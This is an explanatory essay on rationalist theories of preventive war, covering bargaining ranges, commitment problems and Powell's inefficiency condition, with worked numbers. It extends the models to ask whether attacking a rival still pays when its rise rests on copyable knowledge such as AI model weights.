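# Can preventive war stop a rival whose rise rests on knowledge that can be copied?

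## Why would a state start a costly war to avoid being weaker later?

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later, relative to a rival. The state that expects to lose ground is called the declining state, and its rival the rising state. The labels refer to the trend, so a declining state may still be growing, and may be the stronger of the two when it attacks. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, a judgement that the political scientist Fearon (1995) quotes with approval in *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

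Taylor's great powers grew through population, industry and armies. Some power instead rests on designs, skills or files that others can copy, such as the weights of a trained AI model (the file of numbers that makes up the model). An attacker who destroys a laboratory may leave the designs, skills and files intact. Whether a preventive war against such a rival could still benefit the attacker depends on why such a war would ever do so, and the reason is less obvious than it seems.

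### The bargain that beats fighting

Both sides know before a war starts that it will be destructive, so each has a reason to look for a settlement that gives it what it could expect from fighting, without the damage. Fearon gives the example of two people who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each ($50 minus $20), and both do better with any split that gives each more than that, from 31–69 to 69–31.

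Theorists usually model war between states as a costly lottery, in which each side wins with a fixed probability and fighting destroys part of what is at stake. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, such as a territory. The first state wins all of it with probability p, the second wins all of it with probability 1 − p, and fighting destroys a fraction d whoever wins. The first state can expect p(1 − d) from war and the second (1 − p)(1 − d). These sum to 1 − d, so a peaceful division could give each state what it expects from war and still leave d to share. Any division that gives the first state more than p(1 − d) and less than p(1 − d) + d is therefore better than war for both. This interval is the bargaining range. If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

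Slantchev (2014) concludes in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that two states can never both prefer war to the existing border. If one does, the other would rather move the border than fight. Even a state that is certain to lose has something to bargain with, because the winner would still suffer losses.

An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two governments failed to reach a settlement that both would have preferred to fighting. Fearon argues that much of the earlier literature explains only why fighting looked attractive, for instance because a government expected to win or thought the gains would outweigh the losses. He makes the same criticism of the usual explanation of preventive war. The rising state has no wish to fight while it is weak, so the explanation must also show why it doesn't buy off the declining state with concessions.

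Fearon lists three assumptions behind the result: there is some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently; neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake; and the stakes can be divided in any proportion. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the last two matter less than they seem to. Suppose two states want a throne or a holy site that cannot be split. They could award it by a draw with the same odds as the war. The draw would give them expected payoffs of p and 1 − p, while war would give them p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), so both would do better with the draw. But no one can make the loser of the draw hand the prize over. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which arbitration is cheaper than a lawsuit for both parties as long as it is binding.

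### Why the bargain fails

Sometimes states go to war because leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that their opponents do not, and have reasons to bluff. According to Fearon, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese military before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, and Japan's leaders had no good way to correct it. The Russians would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. When neither side knows which settlements the other would prefer to war, a government can demand too much and end up fighting.

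Uncertainty cannot fully explain why states fight, because some wars begin as it lifts. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, whose government became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. He thinks Britain and Germany would have fought at some point even with full knowledge of each other, though he admits that this is a counterfactual judgement. He also cites Fearon's work on civil wars, which continue even though each side usually knows the other's strength and tactics quite well after a few years of fighting.

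The remaining explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it is stronger. States have no court or police force above them to enforce their agreements. A rising state can promise to keep accepting a modest share, but in ten years it will have the means and the incentive to demand more. The declining state can foresee this. This can lead to war even if neither state is misinformed or unusually aggressive.

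Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, and he reads the war as an attempt to stop the growth of an oil power with a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. He notes more briefly that the declining state also cannot commit itself to future action. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, it would keep its bargaining power and have no reason to fight now. But once the rival is strong, giving in will be the better choice, and both states know it.

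Unlike a preventive war, a pre-emptive war is a response to an attack that the state believes is imminent, and the state hopes to gain the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other's promise. He shows that no peace between states will hold by itself if striking first raises the odds of winning enough to outweigh both sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that the pure case is common. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he does not find them reasoning that someone would attack whatever the diplomats settled, and they had been at peace with the same weapons until then.

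Powell shows that first-strike advantages and power shifts lead to war through the same mechanism. A state that holds back from striking first gives its rival the chance to do so. That is a very sudden power shift, because it changes what each side could expect to get by fighting. If a state wins with probability p + f when it attacks and p − f when its rival does, and fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, patient states end up at war whenever 2f(1 − d) is greater than d. Powell finds the same pattern where states bargain over something that is itself a source of strength, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in 1967, since conceding it can make the next demand much harder to refuse.

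Powell also describes a separate route to war. Peace costs money too, because each side has to arm to deter the other, and a state may prefer one war to paying for arms forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union went on indefinitely, the United States might have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. In Powell's model with very patient states, at least one of them prefers war whenever the share of resources that a war would destroy is smaller than the share that both together spend on defence, even if the balance of power is not shifting. A government facing a growing rival will often feel both pressures, which makes it hard to tell from the record which one motivated it.

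### Powell's game, with numbers

A model of preventive war needs more than one round because the problem is what happens later. Powell adapts Fearon's model so that the game runs forever. In each period, the two states have a pie of size 1 to divide. A slice in the next period is worth only a fraction δ of the same slice today. This fraction, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient state. The entire stream of pies is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ = 0.9.

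In every period the declining state proposes a division, and either side may fight instead. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stream from then on, minus the fraction d that the war destroys, and the loser gets nothing. The rising state wins a war fought in the first period with probability p, and one fought in any later period with probability p + Δ.

The declining state can work out its position in two steps. If it fights at once, it expects

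(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

If it keeps the peace, the best first period it can hope for is the whole pie, since the rising state has nothing more to give. After that the rising state is stronger and will accept no less than its new war value, (p + Δ)(1 − d) in each period. The declining state keeps the rest. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ).

With p = 0.3, Δ = 0.4, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 70% chance from tomorrow, and war destroys a fifth of everything. Fighting now gives the declining state an average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a period, for a discounted total of 5.6. Under peace, it gets at most 1 today. From tomorrow it has to leave the rising state 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a period, so it keeps 0.44, which has a discounted total of 3.96. Peace is therefore worth at most 4.96 to the declining state, so it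 fights.

| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 5.6 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Best peace the rising state can credibly offer | 4.96 | 5.04 | 10 |
| Permanent split, 0.66 to 0.34 in every period | 6.6 | 3.4 | 10 |

The last row shows the bargain that the two states fail to reach, a fixed split of 0.66 to 0.34 that would leave both better off than war. The rising state would break this agreement in the second period, when it could get 5.6 by fighting but only 3.4 under the old terms.

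The war destroys 2, although the declining state is only 0.64 short of accepting peace. The rising state would get 5.04 under peace and 2.4 from war, so it would willingly give up more to avoid the fighting. If it could transfer another 0.64 on the first day, perhaps as an asset it could never take back, there would be no war. In the game it can give at most one period's pie, and the result depends heavily on that limit.

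The figure of 4.96 is also a high estimate of what peace is worth to the declining state, because in Powell's version that state makes all the offers and so keeps everything the two save by not fighting. In Fearon's own game, the rising state makes the offers. With the numbers above, the declining state would then get only its war value of 0.24 a period from the second period on, and peace would be worth 3.16 to it.

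Powell states the general rule as an inefficiency condition. Write M₁ and M₂ for what the rising and the declining state can each secure by fighting now, M₁′ for what the rising state can secure by fighting one period later, and B for the value of the whole stream. War follows if

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side is the size of the power shift over one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could get on their own. War occurs when the shift is larger than the surplus. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2, so the difference is again 0.64.

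For very patient players, with δ close to 1, the condition shrinks to

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting before the shift, and the right side is what the war costs. Here the gain is 0.32 and the cost is 0.2. A more patient declining state has more reason to fight in this game, because the rising state can offer only the first pie in exchange for peace, and that one pie counts for less the further ahead the declining state looks. With the other numbers unchanged, the declining state fights only if δ is above roughly 0.79.

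In this example, a fairly small change in what leaders believe about either the destruction or the shift is enough to reverse the decision. If the destruction is a quarter instead of a fifth, war is worth 5.25 to the declining state and the best peace is worth 5.28, so it keeps the peace. If the shift is 0.3 instead of 0.4, peace is again better, by 5.68 to 5.6.

Δ is the shift in power that the declining state expects, which may differ from the one that later happens. This makes the theory hard to test, because data on how power actually shifted don't show what leaders expected beforehand. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, a quantitative study, starts from this problem and builds a model of leaders' expectations before testing the theory. The example also assumes that both sides agree on Δ. A government that overestimates its rival's prospects could start a war that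 the true value of Δ would not justify.

### Slow shifts

Relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist, according to a condition for war derived by Krainin (2015), and a shift may cause war only after some delay. Powell's condition covers only one period ahead, which could suggest that only abrupt shifts are dangerous. Krainin connects his result with power transition theory, an older school that traces great wars to a challenger gradually overtaking a leading state.

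Powell's game can be used to show how a slow rise could lead to war, though the numbers here are illustrative and not Krainin's. Suppose the rising state's odds again climb from 0.3 to 0.7, but by 0.02 a period over twenty periods, and δ is 0.99, as it might be if each period were short. The stream is now worth 100. The step from the first period to the second comes to about 1.3, far below the surplus of 20, so it fails Powell's test.

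But the rising state does not have to use its added strength after one step. It can wait twenty periods and then use its full strength, a prospect worth about 45.8 to it today. It cannot credibly promise to settle for less, so a lasting peace can bring the declining state at most 54.2, while fighting at once brings 56. Taking the whole pie for one more period and then fighting would bring only 54.9.

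If the baseline's jump from 0.3 to 0.7 is instead ten periods away and both sides know it, the declining state loses nothing by waiting while the odds stay the same, and it keeps its share of an undamaged pie in each period of peace. It therefore bargains peacefully until the last period before the jump, then attacks. Someone watching the peaceful years would probably have concluded that the rise was harmless.

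In all of these cases, the value of war depends on a single fight settling the balance for good. The declining state's 5.6 is an average of 0.56 a period, forever, and it gets that only if winning means it never faces the same rise again. If the rival keeps the knowledge behind its rise and begins again, how much of the 5.6 is left?

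## What do the models assume that fighting does to the balance of power?

Theorists make different assumptions about whether one fight settles the balance of power for good. In some models, one side disappears. In others, the war removes a weapons programme but leaves the rival standing, or battles wear both sides down until they reach a settlement, or the rival keeps rising during the fighting.

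### One side disappears

In Powell's simplest game, war ends with one state eliminating the other and taking all of the territory, so no rival is left to rise. Fearon's model of preventive war has the same ending. Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, keeps it in a game where the size of the pie that the states divide varies with the state of the economy. War destroys all of the current pie and a fixed share of every later one, and the winner takes the rest.

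Theorists probably make this assumption mainly because it is convenient. Powell wants to explain why bargaining breaks down at all, and if war ends the game, he can write its value as a single number. His general condition for war uses only the amount that each side can "lock in" by using force, whether or not either side is eliminated, and he applies it to coups and civil wars as well as to wars between states. Any assumption about a war's aftermath therefore goes into that amount. In the example, war was worth only 0.64 more than the best peace, so the declining state should keep the peace if the real aftermath is worth over 0.64, or about 11%, less than a permanent victory.

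The assumption that war eliminates the loser also fits some wars. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and never had to fight it again. A victor that occupies a country for decades can come close to eliminating it as a rival, because the victor can decide what the country's factories make and what its laboratories study.

A more general defence is that "elimination" could be shorthand for any ending with the same average value, including a negotiated one. A state that doesn't care about risk values a 70% chance of the whole pie as much as a certain 70% of it. But this works only if the negotiated share lasts. A settlement that gives the declining state 0.56 a period is worth 5.6 only if the rival still honours it when it is much stronger, and the theory of preventive war assumes that it won't.

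Powell thinks the models are too general for anyone to choose realistic numbers for them, and he concedes that his condition seems to require a suspiciously large shift in power. One reason for suspicion is that a declining state could offset part of a bad change by consuming less and arming more, so a large economic shock may not turn into a large military one.

### The war removes a programme

The rising state also chooses whether to arm. Its economy may grow without anyone intending a threat, but its government has to decide to build a nuclear weapon. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such military investments rather than from economic growth.

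Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when the declining state can see its rival investing in a weapon, because it can threaten to attack and the rival has no reason to pay for a weapon it will never get to use. If the rival can invest in secret, it may hope to finish the weapon before anyone can react. The declining state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. They illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

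Under this assumption, a preventive war doesn't have to eliminate the rival. The winner then faces the same rival without the weapon, and the old balance returns if the investment was the only source of the shift. The assumption fits a weapon that needs a large, recognisable plant, provided the winner can stop the government that built it from starting again.

Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming.

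A small example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that the declining state loses 1 if its rival gets a new weapon and 0.2 if it attacks, and that an attack is certain to remove any weapon. The declining state has no evidence of whether the rival is building one. If it never attacked, the rival would build. If it always attacked, the rival wouldn't build (assuming that the weapon is expensive), and there would be nothing to attack. In the only stable pattern, the rival builds one time in five. Attacking and waiting are then equally good for the declining state, because a one-in-five risk of losing 1 is as bad as a certain loss of 0.2. Four in five attacks therefore hit a rival that is building nothing.

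If an attack removed only half of the threat, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of a hidden programme reached two in five, and at that threshold three attacks in five would be mistakes. If it removed less than a fifth, it would never be worthwhile, even against a rival that was certainly building. The case for preventive war therefore depends on how much of the threat an attack removes, and surviving designs and trained staff reduce that share. Secrecy also matters after an attack, since a rival that hid its first programme may be able to hide the next one.

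### If the cause survives, why does the war end?

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) take up the historian Geoffrey Blainey's point that to understand why wars begin, one has to know why they end. They require any explanation of war between rational governments to be complete, meaning that it accounts for the war's end as well as its beginning, and coherent, meaning that the war ends because fighting has removed whatever caused it.

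Explanations based on private information pass this test, because the two governments learn about each other's strength and resolve from battles and can settle once their expectations are close enough.

The commitment problem is worse at explaining how a war can end. Suppose a declining state starts a preventive war and the two sides sign a peace after a year of fighting. The rival still exists, and its promises are no more credible than before. If the peace holds anyway, peace was possible despite the commitment problem, and it is hard to see how the problem caused the war. If the peace doesn't hold, both states have suffered from the fighting and are back where they started. Leventoğlu and Slantchev say that the political scientist Erik Gartzke had already noticed this difficulty and concluded that any rationalist explanation of war must include private information.

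A theorist can avoid this problem by assuming that the war destroys one of the states. Leventoğlu and Slantchev call this solution trivial and say that the historical record doesn't support it. By their count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 (64%) ended without total military victory, when both sides agreed to stop although they could still have fought on.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers wars of every kind. Most of the 67 wars may have had nothing to do with a rising rival, and those that did may have ended in total victory more often. A settlement can also weaken the loser without conquest, by taking some of its territory or limiting its army.

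The logical half of the objection also needs a qualification, because only a large enough power shift causes war. In the example, a shift of 0.3 was too small. A war that reduced the shift from 0.4 to 0.3 could therefore end in a settlement that both sides kept. The rival would go on rising, but the remaining commitment problem would be too small to fight over. The objection is then only that the theorist must explain how fighting reduces the shift, and by how much.

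### How battles can make peace possible

In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, two players each own some resources and also dispute a prize. In every period they first bargain over how to divide everything, and any division they agree on takes effect at once, so a player can fight with what it has just received. Then each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to attack. If neither attacks, the game ends in peace. If at least one does, there is a battle in which each side loses a fixed amount and one of them may collapse. If one collapses, the survivor takes everything that remains.

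Surprise gives a large advantage. If both players attack, either may collapse, but if only one attacks, only the other risks collapse in that battle.

In one worked example, each player starts with 30 and the prize is worth 12, for a total of 72. A battle costs each side 1 and has an 18% chance of causing a collapse. Each side has a 9% chance of collapsing if both attack, while a side taken by surprise faces the full 18%. A settlement can hold only if each player's share is worth at least as much as a surprise attack. Because the players are identical, an equal division is the most likely to hold.

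| Battles so far | Resources remaining | Equal share | Value of a surprise attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 36 | 37.3 | Battle |
| 5 | 62 | 31 | 32.2 | Battle |
| 11 | 50 | 25 | 28.3 | Battle |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 23.97 | Settlement |
| 13 | 46 | 23 | 23.1 | Battle |
| 19 | 34 | 17 | 16.8 | Settlement |

After eleven battles, 50 remains. If the players agree to take 25 each and one of them then attacks by surprise, the attacker has an 18% chance of taking everything that survives the battle, which is 48. Otherwise the players settle straight afterwards and the attacker gets 24. The attack is worth 0.18 × 48 + 0.82 × 24 = 28.3, which is more than 25, so neither player can trust the other to keep the agreement.

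One battle later, 48 remains and the players can make peace at 24 each. The advantage of surprise is the same as before, but a player who attacks now will not get another chance to settle until 34 remains, seven battles later. That makes attacking worth just under 24. The threat of further fighting is believable because chances to settle are rare.

The opposite is true earlier in the war. For the first five periods, so much is at stake that even a threat to fight until one side is exhausted would not deter a surprise attack. From the sixth period, such a threat would be enough if it were believed, but neither player believes it because both know they will settle when 48 remains. In this model, the prospect of an early peace makes an immediate peace impossible. The chances to settle come closer together as the players use up their resources.

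By the time they settle, the players have together lost 24 fighting over a prize worth 12. Each holds 24 and would have held 30 if it had given up the prize at the start. Neither has made a mistake, because past losses can't be recovered and at each point one more battle was worth the risk.

The example doesn't match the historical pattern very well, though. With an 18% chance of collapse in every battle, the players have about a 9% chance of lasting the twelve battles to the settlement. The other 91% of wars end in the collapse of one side, the ending that Leventoğlu and Slantchev set out to avoid. They chose the numbers as an illustration. A lower chance of collapse would produce more settlements, but it would also reduce the temptation that makes the players fight.

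### Would the same thing happen with a rising rival?

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006), an earlier draft of the article, begins with a declining state's choice between preventive war and waiting. The published version begins with the commitment problem in general and uses surprise attack as its main illustration. It adds that the results have "broader implications", because the same mechanism operates whenever a large and rapid power shift leads to war.

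But neither version models a rising state. Both players' resources can only shrink, and either player can gain the advantage by striking first. Powell's link between first strikes and power shifts explains why the two kinds of war begin in the same way, but it doesn't show that they end in the same way, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

One reason is the source of the shift in power. In the surprise-attack model, Leventoğlu and Slantchev stress that the size of the shift depends on the players' own strategies, especially how long they will fight if one of them breaks the peace. A rival that grows because its population is young or its engineers are learning will be stronger in ten years whatever strategies the players choose, unless the fighting disrupts the source of its growth.

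Destruction could still help bring peace by making the prize smaller, but only if the losses from war don't shrink at the same rate. Suppose that patient states dispute something worth 100, that a war always causes them losses of 20 in total, and that the rival's odds of winning are about to rise by 0.4. The declining state gains about 40 by fighting now, which is more than the 20 lost in the war, so it fights. If the fighting reduces the prize to less than 50, the gain falls below 20 and the states can settle, even though the rival is still rising. But in Powell's game a war destroys a fixed share of whatever is at stake. If that share is a fifth and the prize is worth 100, the declining state gains 32 by fighting and the war destroys 20. When the prize is worth 50, the figures are 16 and 10, so halving the prize brings the states no closer to peace. The same would be true of the surprise-attack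 model if each battle destroyed a fixed share of everything.

A bigger problem is that the surprise-attack model leaves out recovery. The game ends after the first period in which neither player attacks, so nobody can rebuild and try again. In the worked example, the players make peace with 24 each. If each recovered to 25, they would be back at a total of 50, where a surprise attack is worth 28.3 and a settlement fails. These values would change in a model where both players expected recovery. Still, the settlement depends on both sides remaining poor, and a rising state by definition does not remain poor.

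The model also has only one kind of resource. Battles use it up, bargains transfer it, and the survivor takes what remains. Designs and skills behave differently. Fighting doesn't use up a design, and a victor that seizes a copy doesn't take the design away from the loser. War can exhaust the money and equipment a rival needs to use its knowledge, but the rival can replace them.

The part of the argument about threats does carry over. A settlement lasts only if breaking it would lead the other side to fight a costly war. With a rising rival, this gets harder to ensure every year, because the declining state will be less willing to fight again as the rival gains strength.

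### The rise goes on through the war

A war can also leave the rival's prospects unsettled while the declining state learns more about them. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba 2011) combines the two standard explanations for war, shifting power and the belligerents' uncertainty about each other, in one bargaining model. In models with uncertainty alone, fighting tends to end a war because the two sides learn enough to agree on terms. Wolford and colleagues find that learning can instead prolong it.

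The running example shows why, in a simpler setting than theirs. Suppose neither state knows whether the rising state's odds will jump from 0.3 to 0.7 in the next period or stay at 0.3. War is still worth 5.6 to the declining state. If both states think the jump has an even chance of happening, the best peace is worth 6.4 to the declining state, so it settles. If they think the chance is 90%, peace is worth only about 5.2, so it fights. War and peace are worth the same to it when the chance is about 78%. A declining state that went to war because it was 80% sure of the jump would settle if the early battles lowered its estimate below 78%, but would fight on if they raised it.

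States settle when the news is reassuring, so the longer wars tend to be those in which the news was bad. Wolford and colleagues find that a war can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer it lasts. They also find that the familiar patterns from models with only uncertainty, or only a commitment problem, should appear only when the other factor is absent. If they are right, wars that ended once both sides had learned enough are a poor guide to wars against a rising power.

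In their model, a belligerent's war aims also increase as it becomes more confident that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong. A limited settlement leaves the winner facing the same rival with the same prospects, so a government that is sure of those prospects has a reason to demand more, such as disarmament, occupation or a change of regime. Fearon and Powell write total victory into the rules of the game, but in this model it would be something a government comes to want during the war and may not get.

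## What happens to the case for war if the rise resumes afterwards?

A government that fights for total victory may fall short and find its rival rebuilding a few years later. Changing one assumption in Powell's example covers this case. In the original game, a war permanently decides who owns the whole stream of pies. Suppose instead that the declining state loses k when it attacks, and that the attack holds the rival's odds of winning at 30% for T periods. The declining state must then choose again between attacking and letting the odds rise to 70%. This extension is the reference's own, not a published theorem.

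### What a delay is worth

While the old balance holds, the rival accepts 0.24 a period because it expects only that much from fighting (0.3 × 0.8). The declining state keeps s = 0.76, which would be worth 0.76/(1 − 0.9) = 7.6 if it lasted forever. Letting the shift happen is worth 4.96 to the declining state, as in the baseline.

An attack gives the declining state T periods at 0.76. After that it can let the shift happen, which is worth 4.96 at that point and δᵀ × 4.96 today. The attack is therefore worth

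(1 − δᵀ) × 7.6 + δᵀ × 4.96 − k.

This is more than 4.96 only if

k < (1 − δᵀ)(7.6 − 4.96).

The second bracket is 2.64, the gain from holding the old balance forever. The first bracket is the share of that gain secured by a delay of T periods. The condition is the same if the declining state would rather attack again when it next faces the choice.

| Delay in periods | Share of the permanent gain | Highest cost worth paying |
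|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 41% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.72 |
| 14 | 77% | 2.04 |
| 20 | 88% | 2.32 |
| Permanent | 100% | 2.64 |

In the baseline, war destroys a fifth of a stream worth 10, and the declining state bears the whole loss, k = 2, because it makes the offers. An attack that freezes the balance for good is therefore worth 7.6 − 2 = 5.6, the same as war in Powell's game. A permanent freeze is still worthwhile, but a temporary one has to last at least 14 periods, or 14 years if a period is a year. For a limited strike with a loss of 0.5, two periods are enough.

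Patience made war more attractive in the baseline, but here its effect depends on whether the damage lasts. If war destroys a fifth of every future pie, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the delay needed to justify war from 14 periods to 23, because a patient state gives more weight to damage that never ends. If war instead causes a single fixed loss of 2, the same change shortens the delay needed from 14 periods to nine. A strike on a few buildings is closer to the single loss, and a war that wrecks both economies is closer to the lasting one.

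The share of 0.76 is cautious, because a rival that knows it will be strong in a few years might accept less than 0.24 until then, just as it gives up the whole first pie in the baseline. If the declining state could take everything until the shift came, a delay of five periods would make up for a cost of 2. But a government seems unlikely to hand over everything, year after year, to the state that has just attacked it, so the examples below keep 0.76.

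### A rise that no attack can hold back

As T falls to zero, so does the highest cost of war worth accepting. If nothing can stop the rise, then the commitment problem gives the declining state no reason to fight. The rival still can't credibly promise to be moderate once it is strong, and the declining state is 2.64 worse off than it would be under the old balance, but fighting wouldn't recover any of that loss.

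Leventoğlu and Slantchev call it pointless to bear the costs of a war that leaves the commitment problem in place. That is right if the war does not delay the rival's rise, but it goes too far if the delay is long enough to be useful. In the extension, the commitment problem is fully intact when the delay ends, yet an attack can still be worth its costs because the declining state keeps the old terms in the meantime. This also answers their question about why such a war would stop. Once the attacker has destroyed what it can, more fighting would not lengthen the delay. The peace then lasts only until the declining state must again choose whether to attack.

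A rising state can protect itself by being able to rebuild quickly. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller makes this point about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do a broad range of complex tasks better or more efficiently than people. Among the ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed, he lists spare capacity, including among allies, and the ability to rebuild what the attack destroys.

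He also warns that any argument from short delays is weaker when attacking costs almost nothing, because there is then little reason not to try, even if success is very unlikely. Some ways of attacking AI targets would cost the attacker very little. In the example, a sabotage operation that costs 0.02 and would delay the rise by two periods is worth attempting if it has more than about a 4% chance of working. The limiting result rules out attacks only when the delay is zero or the cost is substantial.

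Attacks with a very small k are less tempting than this suggests. Mueller notes that attacks small enough for a government to hide or deny may also have more limited effects, so k and T probably tend to be small together. Levy points out in *Preventive War* that a limited strike can also escalate to all-out war if the target responds with force. A strike with a k of 0.2 needs to delay the rise by only one period, but if it also carries a 30% risk of a war that adds 2 to k, its expected k is 0.8 and it needs to delay the rise by four.

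The value of a delay also depends on how large a shift it postpones. If the rival's odds were going to rise by 0.2 instead of 0.4, even a permanent freeze would be worth only 1.2. No delay would then justify a cost of 2, and a strike that cost 0.5 would have to delay the rise by six periods instead of two. Fearon argues in a chapter of the same collection that AGI is unlikely to give any state a reliable disarming strike against well-prepared nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against them. A lead in AGI would therefore give only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the shift between nuclear-armed states is smaller than many people fear, and so is the benefit of delaying it.

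People seem to respond to the size of the shift. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a laboratory game with two rounds of bargaining and found fewer preventive wars when the odds changed less between rounds. The game ended after the second round, so it can't show how players would respond to a rise that resumed.

### Using the time

The formula assumes that the declining state is in the same position when the delay ends as when it began. If its position has improved by g by then, the largest loss from war worth accepting becomes (1 − δᵀ) × 2.64 + δᵀg.

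The declining state might use the time to arm. Suppose it builds defences that halve the coming shift, from 0.4 to 0.2. Its position at the end is worth 6.4 instead of 4.96, so g is 1.44, and an attack that costs 2 has to delay the rise by six periods instead of fourteen. The defences count in favour of attacking only if the state could not have built them in time otherwise. They also have to be worth more than whatever the rival builds in the same years, and a government that has just been attacked has a strong reason to arm.

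Delay is worth most in a race with a lasting prize. If it lets the declining state win the race and secure the old balance of power for good, g is 2.64 however long the delay lasts, so one period is worth as much as a permanent freeze. Mueller thinks preventive attack might be especially likely when a competitor seems about to win the race for AGI and become far more powerful, perhaps with a monopoly on the technology.

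Copying weakens this argument as well, because a lead that others can copy may not last. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China lets American companies do the pioneering work and relies on espionage to get the results. Chinese leaders might then see an attack on those companies as counterproductive, since it would damage the research they hoped to copy.

A declining state could also seize something and keep it. Suppose it takes high ground or a mineral region that lowers the rival's later odds from 0.7 to 0.6. That is worth 0.72 to the declining state, even if the attack doesn't delay the rise at all. Israel took the Golan Heights in 1967 and still holds them, partly because high ground is easier to defend. A state can therefore have a reason to fight for an asset like this even when it can't stop its rival's rise. The rival could avoid the war by handing the asset over,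 unless doing so would expose it to further demands, which is the problem Powell found in bargaining over sources of strength.

Unlike designs and model weights, chips and laboratory equipment offer this kind of gain, but only while they remain useful and the rival can't buy more.

### A rival that may not start again

The rival might also decide not to resume. If there is a probability q that it gives up for good, the condition becomes

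k < 2.64 × [1 − δᵀ(1 − q)].

An attack that costs 2 and delays the rival by five periods is worthwhile if q is above about 59%. One that costs 0.5 and causes no delay is worthwhile if q is above about 19%. So an attack that leaves the rival's ability to rebuild intact can still be worthwhile if it has a fair chance of changing the rival's mind. A change of mind counts only if the attack caused it, since a rival that would have stopped anyway did not need to be attacked.

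Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states often limit their own future power, for example by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes, to avoid a preventive war. But a rival that would rather stop than face an attack has good reason to stop before the attack comes. The attacker must therefore believe that the rival would learn something from an attack that it could not learn from a threat, such as that the attacker really was willing to strike. A rival is also limited in what it can give up, because it can dismantle a plant but its engineers would still know how to build another.

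An attack might make a negotiated end more likely by setting the programme back. Bas and Coe, who study deals to stop states pursuing nuclear weapons, find that such deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or believed to be close to success, and less likely in between. Destroying the facilities of a half-finished programme could therefore return it to a stage where a deal is more likely. However, they also find that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one. If the rival can rebuild so quickly that a second attack would not be worthwhile, it has little reason to sign. A state that expects a more generous offer later may also turn down the early one and continue its programme.

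A new government might drop the programme, or at least set it back. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model an attacker who watches a rival's nuclear programme pass through two stages and decides when to strike. When they test the model on historical cases, they treat the Iranian revolution as returning Iran's programme to the first stage, although it involved no foreign attack on the programme. They assign the same setback to the Israeli strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the last successful Iraqi strike on Iran's Bushehr reactor in 1988, and the Gulf War. An attacker who hopes for a change of government has to believe that the attack will bring it closer, but an attack could just as easily rally people behind the existing government.

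The attacker may not know whether the rise will resume, in which case q is its best guess. But if the rise might not resume after an attack, it might also never happen without one. In the running example, peace with an even chance of the shift was worth 6.4 to the declining state, well above the 5.6 from a permanent freeze. A government that is certain the rival will rise without an attack, and hopeful that the rise won't resume after one, will overrate war on both counts.

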